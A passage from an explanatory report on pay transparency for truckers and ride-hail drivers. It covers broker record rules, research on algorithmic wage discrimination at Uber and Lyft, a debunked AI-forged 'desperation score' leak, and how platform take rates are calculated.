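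Its November 2024 proposal would require brokers to keep electronic records and provide them within 48 hours of a request. The regulator found no statute in which Congress made the carrier's right to these records non-waivable, so the proposal doesn't explicitly ban waivers. Instead, it makes providing the records a duty of the broker, on the theory that a company can't use a contract to escape a regulatory obligation. The proposal doesn't require automatic disclosure or limit rates or margins.

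The regulator never finalized this version. After nearly 7,000 comments and a change of administration, it wrote a new proposal and sent it to the White House budget office on August 27, 2026, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker transparency proposal heads to OMB* (2026). The text stays confidential during the review, which can last 90 days plus one 30-day extension, until December 25. Carrier Atlas' *Broker Transparency Rule Reaches White House Review After 18-Month Stall* (2026) explains that a new comment period and another White House review must follow before a final rule can take effect. The 1980 regulation therefore still applies in late 2026, and the dispute over waivers continues.

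OOIDA presents the reform as enforcement of an existing right, not as an attempt to control rates. It wants truckers to be able to tell honest brokers from dishonest ones and to contest deductions. But FreightWaves' *FMCSA Says the Broker Transparency Proposal Is Coming This Month* (2026) mentions a survey in which 79% of carriers believed transparency could raise their rates.

TIA replies that when the regulation was written, brokers commonly worked on commission as carriers' sales agents, so the record was relevant to the carrier's own pay. It argues that brokers now buy trucking and resell it at their own risk, and that a reseller doesn't normally show its supplier what the customer paid. It adds that shippers demand confidentiality to keep competitors from learning their costs. The regulator has a fairly convincing answer to the confidentiality objection. The broker would disclose the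 record only to parties to the transaction, and its contract could forbid them to pass it on. The reselling argument is stronger against disclosing the basic margin than against disclosing chargebacks or waiting fees, which depend on what happened to the carrier's own truck.

It is uncertain whether transparency would raise pay. The carrier gets the record only after agreeing on a rate and delivering the load, and the regulator thinks supply, demand and other market factors matter more. But the regulator also says brokers probably benefit from secrecy, since so many insist on waivers.

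Uber Freight's software compares the carrier's price with the cost of a refusal, not with the shipper's payment, so one carrier who learns the shipper's price and holds out will usually just lose the load to another. If many carriers become more demanding, however, q(p) in the pricing equation changes and offers rise. Suppose that in the example the chance of a booking starts to rise from 0 at $700 instead of $600, and still reaches 1 at $1,200. The last offer rises from $900 to $950, and the one before it from $825 to about $888. Transparency could have this effect if carriers learned from past records which lanes and brokers had room to pay more. But carriers fear that brokers will stop offering them loads if they ask for records, and the 2024 proposal does little about that. OOIDA wanted disclosure to be automatic partly so that brokers couldn't single out the carriers who ask.

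### Where truckers have more bargaining power than couriers

A trucker can often look at a load days before pickup, compare it with other brokers' offers, and come back if the price rises. A meal courier has less time to decide because the food must leave the restaurant within minutes, and refusing too many orders may lower the courier's priority for the best ones. Freight carriers can also submit bids and check them against public market rates. They can try to deal directly with shippers, which some brokers cite as a reason to keep records private. Arranging a $20 dinner delivery directly with the customer would rarely be worth a courier's time.

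Bob Chappuis, a manager at Uber Freight, recalls that brokers used to call hundreds of carriers a day to find a truck that needed a load home, a "backhaul", and then offer its owner a low rate. He thinks hidden prices made this discount possible and public prices are ending it. But an algorithm can apply a similar discount to a whole region. De Roo compares two otherwise identical loads at Thanksgiving, one from Miami to Atlanta and one in the opposite direction. Their prices differed mostly because of the freight network: carriers in Miami have fewer options, and freight leaving Florida is usually cheaper than freight going in. A driver in Miami can see the posted price and know that everyone gets the same one, but she still has to accept a low rate or drive north empty.

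Bargaining power also depends on the carrier's size and the state of the market. Uber Freight gives large fleets a direct data connection, and one of the ten largest US carriers uses it for all its load searches on the platform. A trucker with one vehicle often can't even get a waiver clause removed. When rates were high, the number of registered carriers grew from about 603,000 in 2019 to 814,000 in 2022. Demand then weakened, leaving too many trucks for the available freight, and rates fell. *The for-hire market is rewriting broker-carrier relations* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that by September 2026 brokers were committing to established fleets they had vetted. This should strengthen those fleets' position, but makes it harder for a new owner-operator to get a first load.

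## What is known about pay fitted to the individual worker

Uber Freight claims that everyone sees the same price, which a trucker can check by comparing screens with another trucker. A ride-hailing driver may have only seconds to answer an offer and rarely learns what another driver would have been paid for the same trip.

Drivers who complain of unequal pay may mean any of three practices. With ordinary dynamic pay, an algorithm might offer $14 for a trip at 5 p.m. and $11 for the same route at noon, but it would offer every driver the same amount at a given moment. With targeted bonuses, the platform might promise one driver $50 for completing 100 trips in a week and another driver $200. With fitted base pay, the platform predicts the lowest pay a particular driver would accept and offers little more than that. Uber openly uses dynamic pay, and drivers who compared their bonuses have found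 them unequal. Whether any large platform fits base pay to individuals is disputed.

Bonuses alone can make pay unequal for the same work. If two drivers each complete 100 trips at a base pay of $12 per trip, a driver with a $50 bonus averages $12.50 per trip and a driver with a $200 bonus averages $14.

### What a platform gains from knowing each driver's lowest price

Suppose three drivers could each make an identical trip. Their reservation wages are $8, $11 and $14, and each trip brings the platform $16.

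| Pay offered | Trips | Platform's profit | Drivers' surplus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $8 to everyone | 1 | $8 | $0 | $8 |
| $11 to everyone | 2 | $10 | $3 | $13 |
| $14 to everyone | 3 | $6 | $9 | $15 |
| Each driver's reservation wage | 3 | $15 | $0 | $15 |

If the platform has to pay every driver the same rate, it chooses $11. Raising the rate to $14 would add a third trip with a $2 margin, but the platform would also have to pay $3 more for each of the other two. With personalized pay, it can offer the third driver $14 without raising anyone else's pay. Output rises from two trips to three, profit rises by half, and the drivers' surplus disappears.

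The extra trip is a gain, and it is the main argument for letting platforms personalize pay. But a single rate of $14 also produces all three trips and leaves the drivers $9 better off than if they had stayed home, though the platform wouldn't choose that rate voluntarily. The example also holds the customer's price fixed. If competition forced the platform to pass on its savings, customers would get part of the $15.

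The same trade-off appears in the standard economics of employer power. The elasticity of labor supply, ε, is the percentage by which the amount of work people offer a platform rises when it increases pay by 1%. Let v be what a trip brings in and w what it pays. A small raise attracts more trips, each with a margin of v − w, but the platform also pays the raise on every trip it would have had anyway. For a single rate, profit is highest where these effects balance:

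(v − w)/w = 1/ε, or w = v × ε/(1 + ε).

If the elasticity ε is 4, drivers get 80% of the $16 the trip brings in, or $12.80. If ε is 1, they get $8. If they would all switch to a rival over a few cents, ε would be very large and pay would approach $16. *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026) cites a model by Fisher, calibrated to Uber data, in which Uber lowers drivers' earnings by roughly 15%. In the formula, a 15% markdown corresponds to an ε of about 5.7, but this conversion is rough because Fisher's model also includes the customers' side of the market.

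A platform can have this kind of power while paying everyone the same rate. Personalization lets it use each driver's alternatives separately. A driver who runs Lyft and Uber side by side can turn down a poor offer, while one with a car payment due on Friday may take it, so fitted pay would tend to fall furthest for people in the weakest position. (Not always, since a driver may also accept little because the trip takes her home.)

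### How refusals could reveal a reservation wage

Reservation wages can be estimated. Kala reports that Chen and colleagues did so in 2020, using a field experiment and detailed records of drivers' pay and work decisions. Kala also models how a platform could learn from individual refusals. In the model, Uber doesn't know whether a driver's reservation wage is low or high. It offers her a trip, sees whether she accepts, and then makes a second offer for another trip.

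Suppose Uber collects $16 per trip, and some drivers have a reservation wage (the least they will accept) of $8 per trip while others have one of $14. Uber can offer every driver $14 both times, and all of them will accept, but it won't learn which ones would have taken less. Or it can make a first offer below $14 that only the $8 drivers accept. It then offers $8 the second time to drivers who accepted and $14 to those who refused.

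An $8 driver who anticipates this wants compensation for revealing that she would accept $8. If she values a dollar from the second trip at 90 cents today, refusing the first offer is worth 0.9 × (14 − 8) = $5.40 to her, so that offer must be at least $8 + $5.40 = $13.40. A driver who thinks only about the current trip accepts $8 immediately. Over two trips, the farsighted driver makes $21.40 and the shortsighted one makes $16. Without the screening, each would have made $28.

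Uber loses the first trip of every $14 driver when it screens, so screening is worthwhile only if there are enough $8 drivers. In the model, the threshold is (16 − 14)/(16 − 8), or 25% of drivers. It falls to about one in seven if drivers don't look ahead, because screening them is cheaper.

Kala concludes that drivers can raise their earnings by refusing some good offers early on. This is risky for a driver acting alone, because the model assumes that a driver who refuses an offer loses only that trip and always gets another offer. On a real platform, another driver takes the job, and the driver who refused can also lose status or access to trip details. The model also assumes that Uber personalizes offers, so it can't be evidence that Uber does.

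### Dubal's argument and fieldwork

The law professor Veena Dubal gave the practice its usual name in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023). She defines it as paying individual workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas and detailed data on location, behavior, demand, supply or other factors. Her definition also covers dispatch.

Dubal objects to app-based pay only partly because it is low. US wage law rests on two ideas, a minimum price for an hour of work and equal pay for equal work, and Dubal argues that people's sense of fair pay rests on them too. App-based pay violates both expectations, because drivers can't predict what they will earn in an hour and may earn less than someone equally skilled who works just as hard. Many of the drivers she met compared their work to gambling. Dubal contrasts app-based pay with the scientific management of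 the early 20th century, which made harsh demands on factory workers but whose advocates held that workers should know the rules. For these reasons, she wants a ban on pay fitted to the individual worker, one that workers cannot sign away.

The article draws on more than eight years of research among Uber and Lyft drivers who were organizing for better conditions, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area. Dubal spent thousands of hours at meetings and protests, in group chats and in conversation. Drivers told her that Uber's "quests", bonuses for completing a set number of rides, went to only some drivers and varied in amount. Surge payments also differed between drivers in the same area.

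One driver, Domingo, had completed 95 of the 96 rides he needed for a $100 bonus. He waited 45 minutes for the last one, at 10 p.m. in a popular area. He suspected that the algorithm was passing him over because another driver was cheaper. Dubal recorded similar suspicions 28 times between 2020 and 2022.

The fieldwork is good evidence of how drivers experience their pay, and fairly good evidence that bonuses differ, because drivers can compare what their apps show. It is much weaker evidence about causes. A platform has a motive to withhold a ride that would trigger a $100 payment, but long waits also happen by chance, and a driver one ride short of a bonus will remember them. To test Domingo's suspicion, researchers would have to compare his wait with those of nearby drivers who had no bonus at stake. Dubal's sources were activists, who may have been unhappier with their pay than most drivers.

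Dubal's broad definition of algorithmic wage discrimination makes it easy to overstate the evidence for base pay fitted to the individual worker. For example, a study of more than a million Uber drivers found that men earned more per hour than women, and attributed the gap to surge pricing and idle time, experience with the app, and driving speed. Dubal counts this gap as algorithmic wage discrimination because Uber designed the pay structure that produces it. But under that structure, a man and a woman offered the same trip could still see the same price.

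British drivers have similar suspicions. *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's report for the UK's Trades Union Congress, presents accounts from 11 platform workers. Mehmet, who has driven for Uber in London for almost nine years, says his income stays in the same bracket whether or not he works an extra day or two, and he suspects a cap. Khurram thinks Uber relies on new and desperate drivers, but he says a price might also depend on factors such as the hour, local demand, his distance from the pickup and two sets of ratings. He can't tell from his own experience which of these explanations is right.

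There is somewhat better evidence that Uber has studied how to influence drivers with incentives. San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* summarizes a 2017 New York Times investigation, based on interviews with insiders, which found that Uber's social and data scientists had experimented with video game techniques to keep drivers on the road longer, including rewards of little monetary value and alerts about earnings targets. These experiments concerned how long people work, not the base pay of a trip. Uber has also come to rely less on bonuses. According to AllMind AI's *UBER Q3 2023 Earnings Call*, its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in November 2023 that spending on driver incentives had fallen by about 41% in a year, and by about 50% in the United States.

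### The same trip on several phones

Comparing job offers on phones side by side removes most of the differences between trips. In 2023, two brothers opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, but one brother was offered slightly more pay. Michigan Public's *When your boss is an algorithm* (2023) reports the test and one possible explanation from Uber, a $1 bonus per ride for electric vehicles.

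Gardner's *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room* describes a larger test that the media organization More Perfect Union ran in West Hollywood in 2024. Seven drivers laid their phones on a table, and in about 45 minutes Uber offered the same ride to more than one of them 46 times. The offers differed in 29 of those cases, by an average of 12 cents. The group tested Lyft for only about 15 minutes. Lyft's offers differed on 31 of 32 rides, and the average gap between the highest and the lowest was $1.54.

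These tests rule out the simplest account of dynamic pay, in which a trip has one price at any given moment, but they don't show why the prices differed. Novara Media's *Taken for a Ride* reports Uber's explanation that a driver farther from the passenger may get a higher offer. Phones on the same table are equally far from the passenger, but each estimates its position with some error. In Kala's data, a minute of driving seems to add about 47 cents to Uber's base pay, so a 12-cent gap equals only about 15 seconds of driving. Location errors, or offers calculated a few moments apart, could easily cause that. Lyft's $1.54 gap would equal more than three minutes at the same rate, which is much harder to attribute to location error.

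The gap between the highest and lowest offer also widens when more drivers see the trip, even if the offers differ only at random. In the Uber test, the gap was 7 cents when two drivers got different offers and 15 cents when more than three did.

Lyft's offers could still differ because of bonuses, types of car or a pricing experiment that assigns drivers at random. If Lyft were fitting pay to reservation wages, drivers who refuse more offers would consistently get higher ones. Gardner doesn't report the drivers' refusal rates or whether the same drivers always got the higher offers.

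### Pay before and after Uber's switch

Kala tests for that pattern in a draft she labels preliminary, using records of 1.9 million trips by 647 US drivers between January 2021 and June 2025. The records come from the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research group that gathers data from drivers. Uber introduced Upfront Fares in some markets in March 2022 and in more that September, while others kept the old fixed rates. Kala compares how pay changed in each group of markets, adjusting for distance, duration, time, place and the individual driver.

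Her estimates of the loss per trip vary. Her main method gives 76 cents, which isn't statistically significant. An alternative method gives 69 cents, and the draft's conclusion mentions $2.41. When she lets the effect depend on how often a driver refuses offers, the loss is $1.27 for a driver who refuses none and shrinks by about 11 cents for every 10-percentage-point increase in the refusal rate. Both of these estimates are significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. At the average refusal rate of 26%, the loss is about $1, or 6% of average base pay.

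The timing of the losses may explain why early reports disagreed. In March 2022, an Uber spokesman told The Markup that the company had seen no effect on earnings in cities that had used the new fares for more than six months. Kala also finds no loss in the first year, only in later years. That pattern would fit an algorithm that learns gradually, but also a company that simply lowers its rates.

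Kala also finds that drivers' pay for comparable trips became more unequal after the switch, but only in the markets that switched. In those markets, drivers whose refusal rate was 10 percentage points higher earned about 25 cents more per trip. In the other markets, refusal rates made no significant difference to pay. She reads this as a sign that Uber learns drivers' reservation wages and adjusts its offers.

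A simpler explanation is that drivers can now see a trip's pay and destination before accepting it, which they couldn't do under the old system, so they can refuse trips that pay less. Suppose two drivers each get ten offers for identical trips, five at $10 and five at $14. If one accepts everything and the other refuses the $10 offers, the first averages $12 per trip and the second $14. The driver who refuses more earns more per trip, and pay becomes more unequal, even though Uber treated both drivers alike. Kala writes that only Uber's ability to learn about drivers changed, but she also reports that drivers gained this information at the same time. Her data contain only completed trips, so she can't see which offers drivers refused.

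The study is more informative about the effects of Upfront Fares as a whole. Kala estimates that passengers paid $2.60 to $4.85 less per trip and that drivers waited about 1.6 minutes less between trips. An average trip and the wait before the next one together took about 34 minutes, so the shorter wait would offset most of the effect of a 6% cut in pay per trip on a driver's hourly earnings, though she would also drive more miles.

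### What Uber and Lyft say

Khosrowshahi said Uber could do better at "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences or behavior, a remark drivers' advocates often cite. He made it on February 7, 2024, on the call about Uber's 2023 results, according to GuruFocus' *Q4 2023 Uber Technologies Inc Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*, a 2026 report on a lawsuit in Amsterdam, dates the remark to 2023.

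In context, this remark is mostly about dispatch. Uber's CEO had just explained that some drivers want long trips and others short ones, and that some avoid the suburbs. But he also spoke of offering the right trip "at the right price to the right driver", and in Insider Monkey's *Uber Technologies, Inc. (NYSE:UBER) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* he went on to describe upfront fares as "point estimates for every single trip based on the driver". Three months earlier, he told investors that Uber's advantage grows as its software learns which trips drivers accept, refuse or cancel. Computer Weekly asked Uber about the remark for *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses 'behavioural patterns'*, and Uber replied that he meant drivers' preferences, not individual prices.

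Uber said in 2023 that it doesn't personalize fares to individual drivers and doesn't use acceptance rate, total earnings or trip history to calculate them. In 2026 it repeated that it doesn't use a driver's history of accepting or rejecting trips to personalize pay offers. These denials deserve some weight because they are specific, and a false one would be a serious risk for a company facing lawsuits and regulators. But outsiders can't check them, as Dubal says of an earlier denial.

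They also leave room for practices with similar effects, because a statement about fares doesn't cover bonuses or dispatch. Uber's *Pricing Principles one pager*, which concerns customers, rules out using personal data to personalize prices but deals with personalized promotions separately. As for dispatch, suppose that in the three-driver example three identical trips come in at different moments and demand alone sets their pay at $8, $11 and $14. If the software sends each trip to the driver whose reservation wage it matches, the platform makes $15 and the drivers' surplus is zero. Uber could do this and still say truthfully that it never adjusts a trip's price to the driver. Dispatch software that predicts who will accept, as DiDi's does, would tend to match trips to drivers this way even if nobody designed it to hold down pay.

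Lyft has said less. Its representative told the US radio network NPR, whose story Michigan Public republished, that Dubal's paper was biased and relied on cherry-picked data and debunked anecdotes. Lyft didn't say in that response what data it uses to set pay.

### The forged "desperation score"

In January 2026, a Reddit user who claimed to be an engineer at an unnamed delivery app wrote that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score". Drivers who accepted every $3 order supposedly stopped seeing higher-paying ones because the company knew they would work for less. The post got 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it got more than 36 million views on X.

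The Reddit post was a hoax. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how the post's author sent the journalist Casey Newton a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page technical document marked confidential. Google's detection tool identified the badge as AI-generated or AI-edited. A former ride-hailing engineer found mistakes in the document, which even included a proposal to listen through drivers' phones for crying and arguments. The author broke off contact when Newton asked for his name, and later deleted his account. *DoorDash's CEO blasts 'appalling' claim* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Uber Eats and DoorDash denied doing what the post described, and that DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said he would fire anyone who tolerated it.

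The idea was already circulating in December 2024, when a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that Uber bases its offers on a driver's "desperation", as measured by the acceptance rate. The testimony (openparliament.ca, 2024) included no data to support this claim. The post probably spread because it confirmed what many people already believed. Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, notes that some news outlets also lent it credibility before journalists exposed it. The forgery is not evidence of how real platforms set pay. Anyone can now produce a plausible internal document in minutes, so a leak needs confirmation from people or records that its source doesn't control.

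### An experiment that would settle the question

An auditor with access to a platform's pricing software could quickly test whether it fits pay to the individual driver. She would take a real trip and calculate the offer for a driver who accepts 95% of offers. Then she would recalculate it with the data of a driver who accepts 40%, keeping the car, the location and the exact time of the request the same. Any difference would come from data about the driver. She would have to replace the whole profile because, even without the acceptance rate, software can infer the lowest pay a driver would accept from working hours or a home address.

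Researchers without access could run a field experiment. They might recruit 200 drivers with similar cars and records and randomly assign half to refuse every offer below a certain rate for a month, compensating them for lost income. The other half would accept nearly every offer. Then drivers from both groups would put their phones on the same table, with no bonuses running, and record every offer. If the platform fits pay to behavior, the drivers who refused more should get higher offers for the same trips. Random assignment would rule out the explanation that choosy drivers differ in some other way, and recording the offers themselves would remove the problem in Kala's data. Recruiting many drivers would matter more than recording many trips, because a lasting quirk of one driver's account affects all of that driver's offers.

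Even if the phones showed equal pay for the same trip, the platform could still be choosing which drivers to offer the badly paid trips. The researchers would therefore also have to record which trips appeared on only some of the phones, and whether the badly paid ones went mainly to the drivers who had spent the month accepting every trip.

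## How the customer's payment is split between platform and driver

Even if every driver gets the same offer for a trip, the platform may keep a large or a small share of what the customer pays. Under a fixed commission, drivers know what that share is. If the commission is 25%, the driver gets $15 from a $20 trip and $18 from a $24 trip, so $3 of the $4 price increase goes to the driver. A platform that sets price and pay separately can charge $24, still offer the driver $15, and keep the whole increase. Its share then rises from 25% to 37.5%.

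The change also separates the platform's interest from the drivers'. Under a fixed commission, as at DiDi, the price that earns the platform the most also earns the drivers the most. When the platform sets the price p and the driver's pay w separately, it collects (p − w) × N on N trips, and it can increase this by lowering w as long as enough drivers still accept.

One practical argument for a variable margin is that the customer's price is final before Uber has found a driver, while the driver's pay depends partly on the distance to the pickup, as Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) explains. For a $20 ride, Uber might offer $12 to a driver two minutes away and $14 to one eight minutes away, so its take rate would be 40% or 30%. With a fixed commission, Uber would offer both the same amount, and the farther driver would be more likely to refuse. A variable margin could therefore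 leave drivers better off in principle, but whether it has done so depends on the amounts, which Uber mostly does not disclose.

### What Uber's own files show about British drivers

UK data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. For the Oxford study of Uber's pay in Britain, Binns and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that requests this data for gig workers. The 258 drivers who volunteered their data had made more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. At a workshop with 15 drivers, one recalled a trip for which the passenger paid £64 and the driver got £32.

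Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023. Drivers and Worker Info Exchange say it had reached the rest of the UK by that summer. Binns and colleagues compared average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, in the year before and the year after. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay per logged-in hour | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
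| Pay per engaged hour | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Implied utilization | 60% | 53% | −7 points |

The fall from £22.20 to £19.06 quoted in news reports matches the paper, but it is per logged-in hour and before fuel, insurance and other costs. Pay fell by only 3% per engaged hour, the measure Uber prefers. About four-fifths of the fall per logged-in hour therefore came from longer waits rather than lower pay for the driving itself.

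The drop in utilization means that a driver with 30 engaged hours a week waits about 26.5 hours instead of 20. According to the paper's text, waiting rose by just over an hour a week, but its chart is in hours per day, and an extra hour a day would fit the pay figures much better. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for jobs than carrying passengers.

Of the 114 drivers with data for every month of the two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues point out that the two groups had similar pay before the change and then diverged, although the gap narrowed somewhat toward the end of 2024. This is weaker evidence of growing inequality than it seems, because two groups sorted by whether their pay rose or fell will diverge even if the difference was luck.

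Hours and experience didn't explain who gained, but the drivers who did at least as well as before tended to accept somewhat more offers. Kala found the opposite in the United States, where drivers who refused more offers earned more per trip. Both results could be right, because drivers who refuse more offers also wait longer.

The average for the 114 drivers fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. The paper calls this a larger drop than in the full sample, but it is a drop of 8%, compared with 14% in the full sample. Perhaps the £18.52 and £17.07 averages aren't adjusted for inflation. If prices rose by 9% between the two years, the real fall would be about 15%, and the paper's statement would be correct.

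### Whether pay became unpredictable

Binns and colleagues measured how predictable pay was by training models on one year's trips and testing them on another's, using more than 60 variables such as distance, duration and time of day. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, far worse than guessing the average.

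*Uber's insurance story has a $5.8 billion problem* (Sellers, 2026) concludes that models trained on data from before 2023 can't predict pay in 2023 and 2024. The paper's text makes a similar claim, but its table is less clear. A model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on 2023 data, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on 2024 data. It is hard to see why pay in 2023 would resemble pay in 2017 but not pay in 2022. These erratic errors could come partly from changes in Uber's files, where the meaning of the fare data changed in February 2022 and changed back a year later.

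The table shows that the new system soon became about as predictable as the old one, at least for a model with pooled data. The model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on 2024 data. Drivers probably lost much of what they had learned about which trips pay well, but they may be able to learn the new pattern if Uber keeps it unchanged for long enough.

### How the average cut stayed at 25% while the median rose to 29%

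Uber's files don't link payments to trips, so the researchers matched the two by time and compared the driver's pay with the passenger's fare. Uber's commission had been 20% before 2021 and 25% after that, but under dynamic pricing it kept a median of 29% of the fare. On some trips it kept more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger was charged. Only 46% of drivers still received an average of 75% or more of the fare.

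Uber had already responded to a press report of a 47% cut. A spokesman said that such cuts were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the take rate had been stable for many years. The study partly supports him, since the mean take rate was still 25%. But an average of percentages gives a £10 trip as much weight as a £40 one. Take three trips:

| Fare | Uber's cut | Take rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
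| £10 | £1.00 | 10% |
| £20 | £5.80 | 29% |
| £40 | £14.40 | 36% |

The mean take rate per trip is 25% and the median is 29%, but Uber keeps £21.20 of the £70 customers pay, or 30%. Binns and colleagues found this kind of pattern, with higher take rates on more expensive trips.

They also report that drivers earned less per minute on the trips where Uber's cut was largest, but this doesn't support their conclusion that drivers do worse by choosing higher-fare trips. Suppose fares are £1.00 or £1.50 a minute, and pay is 70p or 90p a minute regardless of the fare. The largest cut, 53%, comes from a high fare with low pay, and the smallest, 10%, from a low fare with high pay. If researchers group the trips by Uber's cut, high-fare trips will seem to pay badly, even though pay averages 80p at either fare. The pattern does show that drivers no longer get a fixed share of a higher fare.

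By another measure in the study, Uber's revenue after driver pay rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour a driver was on a trip. This increase is hard to interpret because the starting figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes much of the pandemic and a year in which the commission was still 20%. Raising the commission from 20% to 25% would by itself increase Uber's revenue from the same fares by a quarter. The paper also doesn't mention adjusting these amounts for inflation.

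The weekly take rates that Uber now shows drivers are lower partly because Uber deducts passengers' discounts from the fare. Suppose a £20 trip has a £4 discount and pays the driver £14. Binns and colleagues would calculate a take rate of 30% from the full price, on the grounds that the discount was Uber's choice. But Uber receives £16 and keeps £2, or 12.5%. Uber's method seems better for measuring how much money it keeps.

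### How much of the fall dynamic pricing explains

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing. It has no control group, and passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed. Drivers at the workshop blamed longer waits on an influx of new drivers, which would have lengthened waits under the old fares too. Comparing London with cities that switched a few months later might have helped, but Uber hasn't published the dates.

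The sample is also small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK and consists of volunteers. Worker Info Exchange received the data between October 2023 and December 2024, after the switch, so drivers whose pay had fallen had more reason to take part. Drivers who had already quit are probably underrepresented, which could bias the results in the other direction.

The inflation adjustment matters more for the fall in pay per engaged hour than for the fall per logged-in hour. The study uses the Retail Prices Index, which usually runs higher than the UK's main measure of consumer prices. If the index overstated inflation by 2 percentage points, the fall per logged-in hour would be 12% instead of 14%, but the fall per engaged hour would be 1% instead of 3%. The evidence that drivers earned less for their total time on the app is therefore fairly solid for this sample, but the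 evidence that Uber paid less for the same amount of driving is weak. Logged-in time is also an imperfect measure, because a driver may be waiting on two apps at once.

The date of the change is also in dispute. Worker Info Exchange International, the sister organization of Worker Info Exchange, is suing Uber. Its claim page, *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, dates upfront pricing to 2020 and variable UK commissions to 2022. The Oxford study can't test this because Uber's files lack usable fares from February 2022 until February 2023. If the claim page is right, the study's "before" year already included some of the effect.

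The organization commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses for the lawsuit. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports estimated average losses of £5,300 a year since 2021 for affected UK drivers and €7,500 a year since 2022 for Dutch ones, with real hourly pay falling by £3.44 in the UK and €7.15 in the Netherlands. The two UK figures are consistent for a driver working about 30 hours a week, and £3.44 is close to the £3.14 fall in the Oxford study. But the estimates are one party's evidence in a court case, and both studies obtained their driver data through closely related groups, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

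### FairFare's estimate for Colorado

American drivers generally have no comparable right to their data. For *FairFare* (2025), Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues instead built a website where drivers can share their Uber records through Argyle, a payroll data service. They first planned to use a QR code in the car to ask passengers what they had paid, but drivers warned that a passenger's complaint could get a driver removed from the app.

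With a Colorado drivers' union, the researchers collected 76,625 rides by 45 drivers, from 2017 to 2024. They defined the take rate as

take rate = platform fees / (rider's price − tips) × 100.

The average ride cost $24.71, of which Uber's fees were $7.44, and the paper divides the fees by the full price to get an overall take rate of 30%. The averages for pay, tips and fees add up to nearly the whole price, which suggests that the price includes the $2.82 tip. Without the tip, the take rate is 34%. The researchers also dropped rides on which Uber lost money, which raises Uber's average share.

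FairFare asked drivers to guess their take rate, the share of customers' payments that the platform kept, before showing it to them. They guessed 55% on average and thought 21% would be fair. The actual rate was 33%. Drivers may have guessed too high because they remembered the worst trips best, but they also had no easy way to check. The result was awkward for the union, whose organizers found extreme examples more useful than averages.

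Customers paid $5.93 more for a surge ride than for the average ride, and about half of the difference went to Uber's fees. For airport rides, the most common take rate reported in the paper was slightly higher than for other rides, but the average was 29%, slightly below the overall average.

Uber's take rate peaked at about 44% in 2021–22, fell to about 24% in 2024, and then rose again. Upfront pricing came to many US markets in 2022. If it had steadily increased Uber's cut, the take rate would probably not have fallen afterward. But the average covers only 45 drivers, so a change in who was driving could move it a lot.

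### Why Uber calculates 20% and others nearly 50%

Suppose a customer pays $30 before the tip. The driver gets $15, insurance costs $6, taxes and government fees come to $3, and the platform keeps $6 for everything else, including its profit.

| What counts as the platform's take | Calculation | Take rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything the driver doesn't get | 15 / 30 | 50% |
| The same, leaving out taxes and government fees | 12 / 27 | 44% |
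| Only what remains after insurance as well | 6 / 30 | 20% |

All three are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows how much of the customer's money never reaches the driver, and the last is closer to what the platform gains. A comparison of gains should also subtract the driver's costs. If running the car costs $6, she keeps $9, or 30% of what the customer paid.

Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) describes a test in Portland, Oregon, in which volunteers requested rides and matched with drivers from a local union. According to both sides' receipts, Uber and Lyft took between 43% and 49.5% of fares. On six trips by one driver, Mohamed Drissi, passengers paid about $126 in fares and $16.66 in city and airport fees. Drissi got $66.73 and Uber got $58.41, which is 46% of the fares, or 41% of the total including fees.

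Uber says its US take rate is around 20% after insurance and has been for years. According to its figures for December 2025, insurance accounted for 31% of the average fare in California, 22% in Georgia and 14% in Colorado. Uber also objected that Consumer Reports had put riders and drivers in the same place, so drivers earned almost nothing for the pickup. At the 47 cents a minute in Kala's data, a five-minute pickup would add $2.35 to the driver's pay, or 11% of the average fare on Drissi's trips. But the objection doesn't apply to ordinary trips, such as those in the Oregon data that Princeton's Workers' Algorithm Observatory analyzed for Consumer Reports. On those trips, Uber took 44% of what riders paid and Lyft took 52%.

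Experts who spoke to Consumer Reports consider insurance an ordinary business cost that belongs in the take rate. The law requires insurance, and neither Uber nor the driver can keep money spent on claims, but Uber largely insures itself. According to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, a company that Uber owns and staffs manages a fund that accounts for 95% of Uber's insurance payments. The group also found, as Sellers reports, that Uber's insurance reserves grew from $6.7 billion to $12.5 billion between its 2023 and 2025 annual reports. Larger reserves aren't necessarily hidden profit, since injury claims take years to settle and Uber's business was growing. But any excess belongs to Uber, and drivers can't check the estimate of how much it needs in reserve.

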